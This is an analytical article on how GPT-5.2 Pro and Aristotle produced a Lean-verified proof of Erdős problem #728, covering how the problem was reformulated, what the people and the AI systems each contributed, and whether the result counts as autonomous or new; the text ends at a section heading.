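# The AI solution of Erdős problem #728: how autonomous and how new was it?

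## The problem, the AI systems and the claim of January 2026

Erdős problem #728 is a question in number theory about when one product of factorials divides another. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published it with three co-authors in 1975. In January 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's proof system Aristotle, produced a proof that a computer could check step by step. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, the software engineer Nat Sothanaphan (2026) described #728 as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". People soon disagreed about whether the systems had solved the right problem, how much human help they had received, and whether the argument was new.

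AI systems have since settled much better-known questions. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model refuted Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. Problem #728 is less important, but its forum thread, its formal proof and a readable write-up are all public, so outsiders can examine each part of the claim.

### Erdős's problems and Bloom's website

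Erdős (1913–1996) worked mostly in number theory and in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections. He posed problems throughout his papers and letters, and often offered his own money for a solution. The prizes ranged from $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for questions he thought hard or important. Some of the questions became central to their fields. Others were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until a website brought them back, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a paper that tests AI systems on 68 of the hardest remaining problems.

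Thomas Bloom, the second of those authors, runs the website. He is a mathematician at the University of Manchester who found it hard to keep track of which of Erdős's questions were still unanswered, and in 2023 he began to collect them online. Each problem has a number, a status and its own page, and "Erdős problem" here means a problem on that list. Where Erdős stated a question ambiguously, Bloom works out the most sensible version. In August 2025 he added a comment function, and a community formed in which students and hobbyists argued over proofs with professionals, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the best-known living mathematicians. By late January 2026 the site held 1,179 problems, 483 of them marked as solved.

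Many of the rest are labelled "open". According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies from November 2025, this means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Such a problem may have been solved long ago, or nobody may ever have tried to solve it. Erdős wrote more than a thousand papers, and the answers to his questions are scattered across journals, some under titles too vague to turn up in a search. The same collection reports that GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. A team led by Google DeepMind then ran its own AI system on the 700 problems still listed as open in December 2025 and found that eight of them already had published answers (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous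 Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

### What problem #728 asks

The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. If a and b add up to n, then a!b! divides n!, and the quotient is the number of ways to choose a objects out of n.

Problem #728 concerns how far a + b can exceed n while a!b! still divides n!(a + b − n)!. The factor (a + b − n)!, the factorial of the excess, makes the divisibility easier to satisfy.

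If n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3, then a + b exceeds n by 2. The product 5! × 3! = 120 × 6 = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 720 × 2 = 1440 exactly twice. If n = 6 and a = b = 4, the excess is still 2, but 4! × 4! = 24 × 24 = 576 goes into 1440 two and a half times. The size of the excess alone therefore does not determine whether the division works, and a solver has to find the right a and b.

For large n, the excess of a + b over n is naturally compared with the logarithm of n, which grows very slowly. The natural logarithm of one million is about 13.8. Erdős had shown in the 1960s that if a!b! divides n! without any helping factor, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant multiple of log n. In the version that the website's users settled on, Problem #728 is whether, for any positive constant C and any larger constant C′, there are a, b and n for which the division works with the helping factor and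 the excess lies between C log n and C′ log n. With C = 1, C′ = 2 and n near one million, the excess would have to be from 14 to 27.

The AI systems answered yes. The theorem in Sothanaphan's write-up gives infinitely many triples (a, b, n) for every such pair of constants, with both a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n for any fixed ε between 0 and ½. Such limits matter because very large values of a and b give easy examples with a huge excess, and Erdős's wording did not clearly exclude them.

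### GPT-5.2 Pro, Lean and Aristotle

GPT-5.2 Pro is a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in December 2025. It writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI presented it as one of its two strongest models for science and mathematics, and gave an example from statistics in which researchers asked the model to solve an open question without giving it an outline of a proof, then checked the answer with outside specialists. OpenAI also warned that even highly capable models "can make mistakes or rely on unstated assumptions". A person or a computer program has to check the model's proofs, because one false step can ruin a proof and be hard to notice in a fluent argument.

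Lean is a language for checking proofs by computer. A user writes down definitions, then the exact statement to prove, then a proof in steps small enough for a program to follow. A core program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from results it has already checked. Users usually build on Mathlib, a large shared library of standard definitions and theorems. Mathematicians cannot personally verify every result they rely on, so they tend to trust authors they know and journals they respect. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and credits Lean with easing it. People who have never met can build on each other's work if the computer has checked it.

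Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which appears at the top of the file. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, an entry in a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, gives a formal statement of this problem. In words, the statement is that for every sufficiently small positive ε, every positive C and every larger C′, there are whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! and a + b lies between n + C log n and n + C′ log n. A human reader would forgive a mistake in the range of a quantity or the placement of a "for every", but Lean takes the statement exactly as written.

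When Lean accepts a complete proof, very little doubt remains about its logic. The remaining risks are mostly a fault in the kernel or a trick in the file, such as an extra axiom, a term redefined to make the theorem trivial, or a gap covered by the placeholder word "sorry". Adamczewski and Bloom guard against all of these in their own tests by comparing the submitted statement with a trusted copy, refusing any axiom beyond Lean's standard three, and running the whole proof through the kernel again in an isolated environment.

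None of this shows that the formal statement means what the person who posed the problem intended. Errors of this kind are common. Boris Alexeev, who had used Aristotle to formalize solutions to many Erdős problems and later simplified the formal proof of #728, collected several. The Lean version of Problem 480 required the wrong variable to be nonzero, and Aristotle found a "counterexample" that exploited the mistake. In Problem 56, the conjecture itself was faulty. Two mathematicians had published a real counterexample in 1994 with a parameter equal to 212, but when Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, tried to formalize their work, Aristotle returned a trivial one with parameters as small as 2, because the conjecture lacked a condition that everyone had assumed. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) concludes more generally that a proof of an encoded or weakened statement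 does not by itself settle the intended conjecture. Lean also cannot show whether a proof is new, since its kernel accepts a theorem published fifty years ago just as readily as a new one.

Aristotle is Harmonic's system for producing Lean proofs. A user can give it an argument in ordinary prose and receive a Lean file, but the system has to work out much of the mathematics itself, because prose arguments leave out a great deal that Lean requires. According to the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025), a language model first drafts an informal proof and breaks it into a chain of lemmas, small intermediate results that each need only a short argument. It then writes the lemmas as Lean statements and uses Lean's error messages to correct them. Next, a search program tries to prove each lemma. At each step, a trained model proposes moves and estimates which lines are promising, and Lean shows what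 each move leaves to prove. If the main theorem is still unproved, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved, writes new ones and tries again.

The system can therefore repair gaps in an argument supplied by a person or another model, and it can also work without one. It wrote formal proofs for five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading contest for school students, which is equivalent to a gold-medal score. In late 2025 Alexeev gave it the formal statement of Problem 124, then listed as open, and it produced a proof overnight. For #728, broadly, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied the informal argument and Aristotle wrote the Lean proof. Because Aristotle can fill gaps, the division between them is less clean than the word "translation" suggests.

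### Tao's announcement

The operator, who put questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and passed its answer to Aristotle, was Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge. Since December 2025, he and Liam Price, a friend from an online AI forum, had been trying the newest models on batches of Erdős problems. Nature reported that Price has no formal training in mathematics. Barreto posted a first formal proof on January 4, 2026. Other users of Bloom's site judged it a partial result, and a second proof followed on January 6.

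Tao then announced on the social network Mastodon that the use of AI on Erdős problems had "passed a milestone". The sentence announcing this contains many qualifications, each about a different part of the claim.

Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" and "after some feedback from an initial attempt". This wording allows for a human contribution of unspecified size. It also indicates that the systems did not reach the final result in one uninterrupted run.

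Tao wrote that the solution was "in the spirit of the problem", adding in parentheses that the website's community had reconstructed that spirit. He explained that Erdős had misformulated the question and that a version in line with his likely intention had existed for only a few months. At the time, there was concern about whether AI proofs answered the intended question. Aristotle's overnight proof of Problem 124 had turned out to solve a late rewording by Erdős that was much easier than an earlier version, which still appears to be open.

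Tao wrote that the result did not appear in the existing literature "to the best of our knowledge". Barreto had good reason to welcome this caution, because on Christmas morning he had announced a solution to Problem 333, which he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved it. For #728, a forum participant known as KoishiChan, who had a record of finding such papers, searched and found no earlier solution. The search did find related results, and Tao acknowledged in the same sentence that "similar results proven by similar methods were located".

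In the rest of the post, Tao said that the result demonstrated a genuine increase in what AI tools could do over recent months, and that it fitted a pattern in which AI applied existing methods to Erdős problems. In most of the previous cases, somebody later found a solution in the literature. Nobody had found one for #728, which is less surprising given that a question without a sound formulation attracts few papers. Tao added that the solution itself interested him less than how quickly people could now use AI to write and rewrite an explanation of a proof.

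Reactions were divided. Sceptics pointed to earlier work. Barreto, a co-author of Feng and colleagues' paper, stressed in it that the argument closely follows earlier human ones, and the number theorist Carl Pomerance soon showed that the methods of his own 2015 paper could be extended to give the result. Others objected that the systems had answered a question the forum had repaired, not the one Erdős wrote down. Sceptics also noted that people had chosen the problem, written the prompts and returned to the model when the first attempt fell short. But Sothanaphan called the proof a milestone, and Feng and colleagues, despite their warnings about hype, listed #728 among the problems that AI had resolved autonomously. Some of the praise was for the whole run of results that month. On January 23 the Rényi Institute (2026), a mathematics institute in Budapest, published a notice with a headline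 about a "historic moment", in which Dániel Varga hoped that AI would bring breakthroughs in fields from physics to medicine. The notice named Problems 205 and 652 but not #728.

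## Checking which version of the problem was solved

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Whether the proof also solves Erdős problem #728 depends on what Erdős and his co-authors meant to ask. That is harder than usual to determine, because the question they printed in 1975 has several solutions that take only a line or two to check.

### Why the question fails as written

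Erdős, Graham and colleagues posed the question near the end of their 1975 paper, *On the Prime Factors of (2n)*, in a passage they introduced as "a few random remarks". They asked whether a!b! can divide n!(a + b − n)! when a and b are both greater than εn and a + b is greater than n + c log n. Bloom's version on the website kept these conditions, wrote the constant as C, and added that C and ε should be "sufficiently small". Neither version has an upper limit on a or b.

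The simplest way to exploit the omission is to set a = b = n. Then a + b − n = n, so both products equal n! × n! and their quotient is 1. For any C, n is larger than C log n once n is large enough, so this choice answers the question as printed.

Requiring a and b to be smaller than n does not help. Let a be a divisor of n, and let b = n − 1. The excess is now a − 1, and the quotient is

n!(a − 1)! / (a!(n − 1)!) = n/a,

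which is a whole number because a divides n. If n is one million and a is 500,000, the excess is 499,999, while log n is only about 13.8.

The team behind AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, supplied another kind of example, with very large a and b. Such examples are easy to build. Any b greater than n works if a is chosen so that the excess a + b − n equals the product (n + 1)(n + 2)…b, which is b!/n!. Dividing (a + b − n)! by a! leaves the product of the numbers from a + 1 to a + b − n. The last of those numbers is b!/n!, so b!/n! divides the product, and a!b! therefore divides n!(a + b − n)!. For n = 10 and b = 20, the excess is 670,442,572,800.

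It is hard to believe that Erdős wanted any of these trivial solutions. Just before asking the question, the authors recalled his theorem from the 1960s, which puts a logarithmic limit on the excess when there is no helping factor. They then speculated that this limit might be "due only to the small primes". The factorial of the excess is a product of small numbers, so it supplies small primes and little else. This suggests that the question was whether those primes are enough to get past the logarithmic limit. The trivial solutions do not test this, because nearly everything in them cancels.

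### Two repairs

The first repair is to add the missing upper limit on a and b. Sothanaphan gives one way to do this, requiring both to be at most (1 − ε)n. This excludes a = b = n, every example with a or b above n, and b = n − 1 when n is greater than 1/ε.

Instead of such a bound, Google DeepMind's formal statement requires the excess to be less than C′ log n. For large n the effect is much the same. If a is greater than εn, then b must be less than (1 − ε)n + C′ log n, and the logarithmic term is tiny next to n. A note with the formal statement describes the version then on the website as "simpler (trivial)" because it lacked this restriction.

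The other repair concerns C. "Sufficiently small" could apply to ε alone or to both ε and C, and how hard the problem is depends on which reading is meant.

If C only has to be small, the 1975 paper already contains the answer. In the paragraph before the question, Erdős and colleagues state that (2n)! is divisible by n! times the factorial of n + c log n (rounded down) for almost all n, with c a suitable positive constant. They call the proof fairly simple and omit it. To apply this to the problem, we replace its n with 2n and set b = n and a = n + c log n (rounded down). Then a!b! divides (2n)!, so it also divides (2n)! times the factorial of the excess. Both a and b are close to half of 2n, so they also satisfy the new upper bound.

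The remark about small C does not carry over to large C, as counting factors of 2 shows. By Legendre's formula, the number of 2s in m! is m minus the number of 1s in the binary form of m. If a!b! divides n!, then n! must contain at least as many 2s as a! and b! together, so the excess is at most the number of 1s in a and b combined. Numbers up to n have at most about log₂ n binary digits, so the excess is at most about 2 log₂ n, or roughly 2.9 log n. For any C above 2.9 and large enough n, a!b! therefore cannot divide n! without the helping factor.

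This is good evidence that the intended problem allows C to be arbitrarily large, because authors seldom pose as an open question something they have just called fairly simple to prove.

### What each proof settled

The January 4 proof covered small values of C. According to Sothanaphan, it settled one possible reading of the problem, but the forum's participants called the result partial because they were not sure that reading was the right one. Given the remark in the 1975 paper, "partial" was a fair description.

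The participants had by then identified the version they regarded as the real problem. After Barreto went back to GPT-5.2 Pro, the model replied that its argument could be extended to that version, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof on January 6. That proof gives infinitely many solutions in any window, however large the positive constants C₁ < C₂:

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n.

Google DeepMind's entry also records that in all the solutions b is exactly n/2 and a exceeds n/2 by a multiple of log n. Both are well below n, so it doesn't matter which of the two upper limits is used.

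| Reading of the question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| As printed in 1975, with no upper limit | a = b = n |
| a and b at most (1 − ε)n, C small | The remark in the 1975 paper; the January 4 proof |
| a and b at most (1 − ε)n, C as large as one likes | The January 6 proof |
| Excess between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, for any C₁ < C₂ | The January 6 proof |

Later accounts sometimes treat the two proofs as one. Quanta Magazine, for example, dates the solution to January 4, when only the small-C version had been proved.

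Sothanaphan describes #728 in a more open-ended way, as asking how large the excess can be, and a theorem about multiples of log n does not fully answer that. Tao pointed out that the same argument works for an excess of up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually exceeds every multiple of log n. But the 1975 paper asked a yes-or-no question, so a proof that the answer is yes is enough to resolve it.

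### Was it an easier variant?

Critics objected that the AI systems had solved an easier variant that people had put together shortly before the attempt or even during it. Zeyu Zheng noted that the corrected statement had been open for about a day. Tao wrote that the reconstruction had come "in the last few months".

Zheng and Tao were probably counting from different events. Forum participants agreed on the version with arbitrary C after seeing the January 4 proof, and the Lean proof of that version followed on January 6, which fits Zheng's figure. Tao may have been counting from when people first noticed the trivial solutions and began adding conditions to exclude them. The website had allowed comments only since August 2025, so "a few months" is plausible for that longer process.

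On either count, the objection is at least right that mathematicians had not tried and failed to prove the corrected statement, because it did not exist until recently. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 Pro compares with people who have worked hard on a problem.

The charge that the variant was easier is weaker. The variant was certainly not easier than the printed question, which a = b = n answers, and it was harder than the version the systems had solved first. If the participants had wanted to give AI a success, they could have accepted the January 4 proof, but they asked for a stronger result, which the systems then proved. The critics have not proposed a harder yes-or-no question that Erdős might have meant and that the January 6 proof leaves open. That proof covers every C, and Sothanaphan's version of the theorem covers every ε below ½.

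Bloom's website accordingly describes the result as answering the question in the spirit intended. The note in Google DeepMind's entry is slightly more tentative: "This appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended." The caution is reasonable, since nobody can now ask Erdős and the evidence for this reading is the surrounding paragraph. Some press coverage was less precise. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* described the solution as staying true to the original question, but that description fits a = b = n equally well.

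The topic of problem #728 is 50 years old, although nobody had stated the problem correctly in that time. The logarithmic limit, the helping factor and the idea of combining them are all in the 1975 paper, and a specialist who read that page closely could have repaired the question at any time since. But calling a problem "open for 50 years" usually implies that it resisted attempts to solve it, and there is no sign of such attempts here. It would be accurate to say that AI answered a question from 1975 after people had worked out the intended version.

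### The opposite outcome in Problem 124

Aristotle's November 2025 proof of Problem 124 is a case where the "easier variant" objection succeeded. The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of several given whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. The easier version allows all powers, while the harder version excludes the smallest ones, including 1.

That makes a great difference because of a known result called Brown's criterion. If a list of whole numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and no number exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries in the list. The list in Problem 124 meets these conditions when the small powers are included. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes a comment in which Tao explained that Erdős had "omitted a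 key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of the criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

Bloom gave the background in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn (2025) started on the Lean community's chat server. Erdős and three co-authors had asked the harder version in a 1996 paper. The easier one appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and simply miswritten it. There was some evidence against this, because the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, so Erdős and his co-authors may have overlooked it. Bloom also warned against making much of the phrase "open for 30 years". He himself, for example, had put the problem on the website without trying to solve it.

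Erdős's statements of #124 and #728 each contained a mistake that made the problem too easy. Aristotle proved the flawed version of #124, and Bloom thought the proof had no bearing on the harder version. For #728, the systems ended up proving the corrected version.

### How often correct answers miss the point

A Google DeepMind team measured how often its AI system solved the wrong version of a problem. In December 2025, the team ran the system, Aletheia, which writes its arguments in ordinary prose, on 700 open Erdős problems. Aletheia marked 212 of its own answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of those and judged 63 to be technically correct. Feng and colleagues report that 50 of the 63 had misread the problem in a way that did not capture Erdős's intent, which often made it trivial.

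Most of these failures came from ambiguous or incomplete problem statements. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's website uses, and it often chose another legitimate meaning of a technical term. For instance, it might read "convolution", a way of combining two sequences, as additive convolution when the problem meant Dirichlet convolution, which follows a different rule. In other cases Bloom's website or Erdős had left something out. The figure of 50 in 63 is therefore not a fair error rate for #728, because the forum examined that problem's wording in public and sent the first answer back. But it does show that we can conclude little just from hearing that an AI system has correctly solved a listed problem.

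Problem 75 shows how deep such a flaw can be. It concerns infinite graphs, which are infinite networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give every pair of joined points different colours. Erdős asked for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts all contain large sets of points with no lines between them. Aletheia found a correct answer by applying a theorem published in 2020. A different internal model answered a stronger form of the question, although the team had to add an assumption to repair one step.

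Outside experts then told the team that the problem was not the intended one. The graph was also supposed to have only ℵ₁ points, and the solution to the stronger form used a graph with many more. Bloom had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it. Erdős had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with two co-authors and in another 1995 paper. Finding the error required knowing those other papers, because the website matched its source.

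### A procedure for checking a formal statement

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in the thread about Problem 124 that "before everyone goes crazy", someone who cares about Erdős problems first needed to confirm the statement. For a problem like #728, that person could proceed as follows.

1. **Read the sources.** Find every paper in which the author posed the question, and read the text around it. If the authors say on the same page that they can already prove a certain version, they probably meant a different one.

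2. **Translate the formal statement back into words.** Check the range of each quantity, the order of "for every" and "there exists", and any local conventions. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. An expression such as (a + b − n)! could then have an unintended meaning when a + b is less than n. In the formal statement of #728 this cannot happen, because another condition makes a + b greater than n.

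3. **Try to solve it cheaply.** Set variables equal to each other, to 0 or 1, or to something enormous. If this works, find out how much of the statement it settles. With C = 10 and C′ = 11, the formal statement of #728 does have a trivial solution, a = b = n = 36, because 36 lies between 10 log 36 (about 35.8) and 11 log 36 (about 39.4). But the statement has to hold for every pair of constants. Inside any window there is a narrower one that excludes all the excesses available for small n, so a full proof must supply solutions with large n. There, the trivial solutions overshoot the window.

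4. **Compare the theorem with every serious reading.** If the proof covers all of them, as the January 6 proof does for the yes-or-no readings of #728, it matters less which one the author had in mind.

5. **Fix the statement before the next attempt.** Adamczewski and Bloom do this in their benchmark, where every AI system has to prove or disprove the same Lean statements. For #728, the forum settled on its version after the first attempt but before the second, so the successful proof had a target that people had chosen without knowing whether the systems could reach it.

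## Tracing what the people did and what the AI systems did

Several people and two AI systems developed the proof of the intended problem over three days in January 2026, passing material back and forth. Much of the exchange is public in the #728 thread on Bloom's website. Sothanaphan, whom Quanta Magazine describes as the forum's most prolific participant, summarized the exchange, with dates, in an appendix to his paper.

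### From the first prompts to the finished proof

Barreto told Varsity, a student newspaper at Cambridge, that he began working on Erdős problems in earnest in November 2025, after Aristotle had partly solved one. He thought some of the others might be within reach of an undergraduate. By early December he had solved one in number theory, his speciality, without AI.

He and Price then started giving the problems to language models. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, they picked problems at random from Bloom's website and used a free version of ChatGPT, until an AI researcher gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. The article does not say how they chose #728. The choice took some mathematical judgement if Barreto noticed a promising question in his own field, but none if they drew it at random too.

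Aristotle's partial proof, which Barreto announced on January 4, started from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The Decoder reports that this argument contained minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically.

On January 5, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could extend its argument to the forum's version. On January 6, Aristotle turned the reply into the second formal proof, and Alexeev ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it. KoishiChan searched for earlier solutions, and Tao found more related papers and suggested further ideas. Sothanaphan turned the simplified Lean file into a paper.

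| Contribution | Who or what made it | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Barreto and Price | By January 4 |
| Prompts for the first attempt | Barreto and Price, with help from the model | By January 4 |
| First informal argument | GPT-5.2 Pro | By January 4 |
| Repair of minor errors, first formal proof | Aristotle | Announced January 4 |
| Verdict of "partial", choice of the intended version | Forum participants | January 4–5 |
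| Request to extend the argument | Barreto | January 5 |
| Extended informal argument | GPT-5.2 Pro | January 5–6 |
| Second formal proof | Aristotle | January 6 |
| Simpler formal proof | Aristotle, run by Alexeev | January 6 |
| Literature search | KoishiChan, with additions from Tao | After the second proof |
| Readable paper | ChatGPT and Sothanaphan | After the simpler proof; revised by January 27 |

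It is not entirely clear how Barreto and Price divided the work. Sothanaphan names Barreto alone as the operator and credits him with producing the original proofs. Quanta Magazine says that he and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro together to find the solution, and that Barreto then used Aristotle. The two accounts are compatible if Barreto did the posting and ran Aristotle.

Sothanaphan also thanks a forum participant with the username Leeham, whom he lists separately from Barreto. The username sounds like "Liam", so Leeham may be Liam Price, but this is a guess. Sothanaphan does not give Leeham's real name, and none of the press articles about Price mention the username.

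Sothanaphan writes that the input Barreto gave Aristotle was "based on" GPT-5.2 Pro's informal argument, which could mean that Barreto pasted in the model's text unchanged or that he tidied it first. There is no sign that he changed the mathematics, but if he did, that would matter more than Aristotle's own repairs, which affect only how the two AI systems should share the credit.

### How the operators prompted the model

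The operators divided the work among separate instances of the model, meaning conversations that do not share a memory. One instance with web access wrote a short prompt. Another, without web access, received the prompt and wrote the proof. A third checked the result.

Journalists have mostly described the checking. Price told Quanta Magazine that he asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh instance examine it, and repeats this until a solution looks workable. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes a similar routine, in which Price and Barreto have ChatGPT find its own errors and try again until it reports that the proof looks correct. Both articles describe the pair's general habits and do not say how many rounds #728 took.

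In December, the pair had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway on a problem when they told it that nobody knew the answer. So they learned to hide that a problem was unsolved, which Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". This helps explain why they kept one instance off the web. An instance that could search might have found Bloom's page and seen the label "open", whereas this one had only the prompt and its training to draw on.

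It is uncertain why the label has this effect. One plausible explanation is that people writing about open problems mostly give background, partial results and remarks about difficulty, so a model that recognises an open problem tends to do the same. If the problem looked like an exercise, the model would be more likely to attempt a complete proof.

The deception gave the model a false belief about the difficulty of the task, but no step of the argument. Working out that this helps took some skill and much trial and error. The deception is also risky, because a model that expects an easy proof may write a bad one when no easy proof exists. Having another instance check the answer only partly reduces this risk because, as Castelvecchi notes, language models still miss many errors and report errors that are not there. For #728, Lean supplied the check that the operators could not get from more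 prompting.

Cutting off the web also made it harder for the model to copy a published solution, but did not rule this out, because GPT-5.2 Pro may have been trained on relevant papers. The lack of a search tool is therefore only weak evidence that the argument was new.

### The disputed observation

Around the time of the second proof, some people came to believe that GPT-5.2 Pro had built its extended argument on a person's mathematical observation. If that had been true, only the partial result of January 4 would have been the AI systems' own work. Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding and that nobody had given the model such an observation.

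The suspicion was reasonable. Between the two attempts, people who knew a lot of number theory had discussed the problem in public. Barreto had evidently followed the discussion, since he asked the model about the version they had agreed on. He was also capable of contributing an idea himself, because he had just solved a different number theory problem without help.

Even a very short hint could have been useful. In Sothanaphan's write-up of the final proof, the same method works for every C, though a larger C requires a larger n. If the January 4 argument had the same structure, one sentence pointing this out could have given the model most of what it needed to extend the result from small constants to all constants. But in that case it is also quite believable that GPT-5.2 Pro needed no hint. Once the target version was clear, it may only have had to recheck its own estimates and find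 that they supported a stronger result than it had claimed.

According to Sothanaphan, Barreto passed on the goal but not the method. Asking "does your argument also work for every C?" gives a model something to prove, while "your estimate works for any constant if n is large enough" would also show it how. The question still helps a little, because it suggests that the extension is worth trying. A mathematician might get the same help from a referee who asks whether a theorem holds more generally, and would not normally credit the referee as a co-author.

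Tao then vouched for the claim that the AI systems had worked autonomously, and Sothanaphan says this helped strengthen the forum's consensus. Tao's phrase, "more or less autonomously", was more cautious than Sothanaphan's "confirmed". Sothanaphan doesn't say whether Tao had examined the prompts or had just found Barreto's explanation convincing. Tao's support shows that a careful mathematician who knew the case accepted the explanation, but it may not be independent evidence of what happened in the conversations with GPT-5.2 Pro.

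### What depends on the operators' word

Anyone can download the Lean file and run it to check the proof, so readers do not have to trust Barreto or Price that the theorem is correct. But the file cannot show who thought of the steps, because a proof that a person had planned in detail would pass the same check.

The forum thread is good evidence of what happened publicly, including the January 4 announcement and the participants' decision to call the first result partial. Sothanaphan shared links to his ChatGPT conversations for the paper, so readers can see how the text developed, although he made further changes afterwards.

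What happened in private is harder to check. Sothanaphan cites Barreto's clarification, not a transcript, on whether a human observation went into the second attempt. The operators' accounts are also the only evidence of why the problem's status was hidden and how work was divided among the instances. A complete transcript of the January 5 conversation would be much stronger evidence about the disputed observation because it would show every word the model received, but it would not show whether someone had first tried out an idea in another conversation.

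Barreto stood to gain if the solution was judged autonomous. Varsity reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups approached him in the weeks around the result. He had also wrongly announced a first before, with Problem 333. But that mistake was about what was already in the literature, and he admitted it publicly and asked other users to search more carefully. He had once hoped to do a doctorate in number theory, so he also had a reason to claim part of the mathematics for himself. Instead, he said in the interview that "anyone interested in these problems could have done this". On balance his account is credible, and no specific evidence contradicts it.

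### Whether the write-up was part of the solution

People also helped make the proof readable, which a sceptic might count as human help with the solution. Most people will read the proof in Sothanaphan's paper, which is clear and well organised, unlike GPT-5.2 Pro's first argument and Aristotle's Lean code.

Sothanaphan says that ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the text. He says he checked everything by hand, to about the standard he would apply to a paper of his own before submitting it to a journal, and rewrote significant parts himself. None of the drafts in the main conversation he shared is the final text.

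All of this work came after Lean had verified the proof, so it can help people understand the proof but cannot have helped to find it. Sothanaphan worked from the simplified Lean file that Alexeev obtained on January 6, and his paper includes a table that matches each of its 14 main lemmas to a place in that file. He keeps one lemma that his own version never uses, because the Lean file relies on it.

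The objection has some merit when people use the paper to judge GPT-5.2 Pro's mathematical ability. Aristotle turned the model's argument into Lean and then simplified the Lean proof, ChatGPT turned the result into prose, and Sothanaphan revised the prose. Any of these steps could have reordered the argument or removed a clumsy detour. The paper is therefore a reliable record of the final proof, but not of how GPT-5.2 Pro first presented the argument.

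The paper also contains material that the systems did not produce between January 4 and 6. Sothanaphan added a more general theorem that covers two further Erdős problems, and an appendix with sharper constants. ChatGPT drafted the appendix, and he edited and checked it. The appendix includes what he calls a "key new idea", a more exact way of counting carries (the digits passed along in addition). That idea came later, so it should not affect how the January 6 proof is judged.

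Presentation mattered more for Problem 1196, which Price solved with GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman told Scientific American that ChatGPT's raw proof was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. A human reader therefore helped establish that the model had a proof at all. For #728, Lean had already verified the proof before Sothanaphan began to write.

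### Tao on AI and mathematical writing

Several forum members used different AI tools to put the Lean proof into ordinary language, fill in missing explanations and connect it with earlier research. This rapid rewriting interested Tao more than the solution did. The Decoder quotes his view that one version was "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", although a reader could follow its main ideas. After more rounds of revision, he thought the text was close to an acceptable standard for a research paper.

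Tao compared this with how mathematicians usually write. A readable manuscript takes them a long time to produce, so when a referee asks for changes, they tend to repair only one lemma, because reorganising the whole paper would be a lot of work and could introduce new errors. Tao suggested that with AI tools to rewrite the text and Lean to check the argument, people, including those who had not found the proof, could produce many versions of it for different readers.

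He preferred people to write most of the essential parts of the official paper, but could see a case for leaving routine proofs to a combination of AI text and Lean code. The looser, AI-written versions would accompany this paper rather than replace it.

Fast writing has also caused problems on Bloom's website. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages after asking an AI system to find the proof, check it and write it up, and that "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it". Sothanaphan also used ChatGPT for much of the writing, but he started from a proof that had been checked in Lean, and he read every line of the text himself.

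## Deciding whether the work counts as autonomous

Tao wrote that AI had solved #728 "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt. The Decoder reported this under the subheading "GPT-5.2 Pro cracks an Erdos problem on its own", which leaves out both the feedback and Aristotle. People who agree on everything that Barreto and the forum did can still disagree about whether the solution was autonomous, because they use the word differently.

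### What people mean by the word

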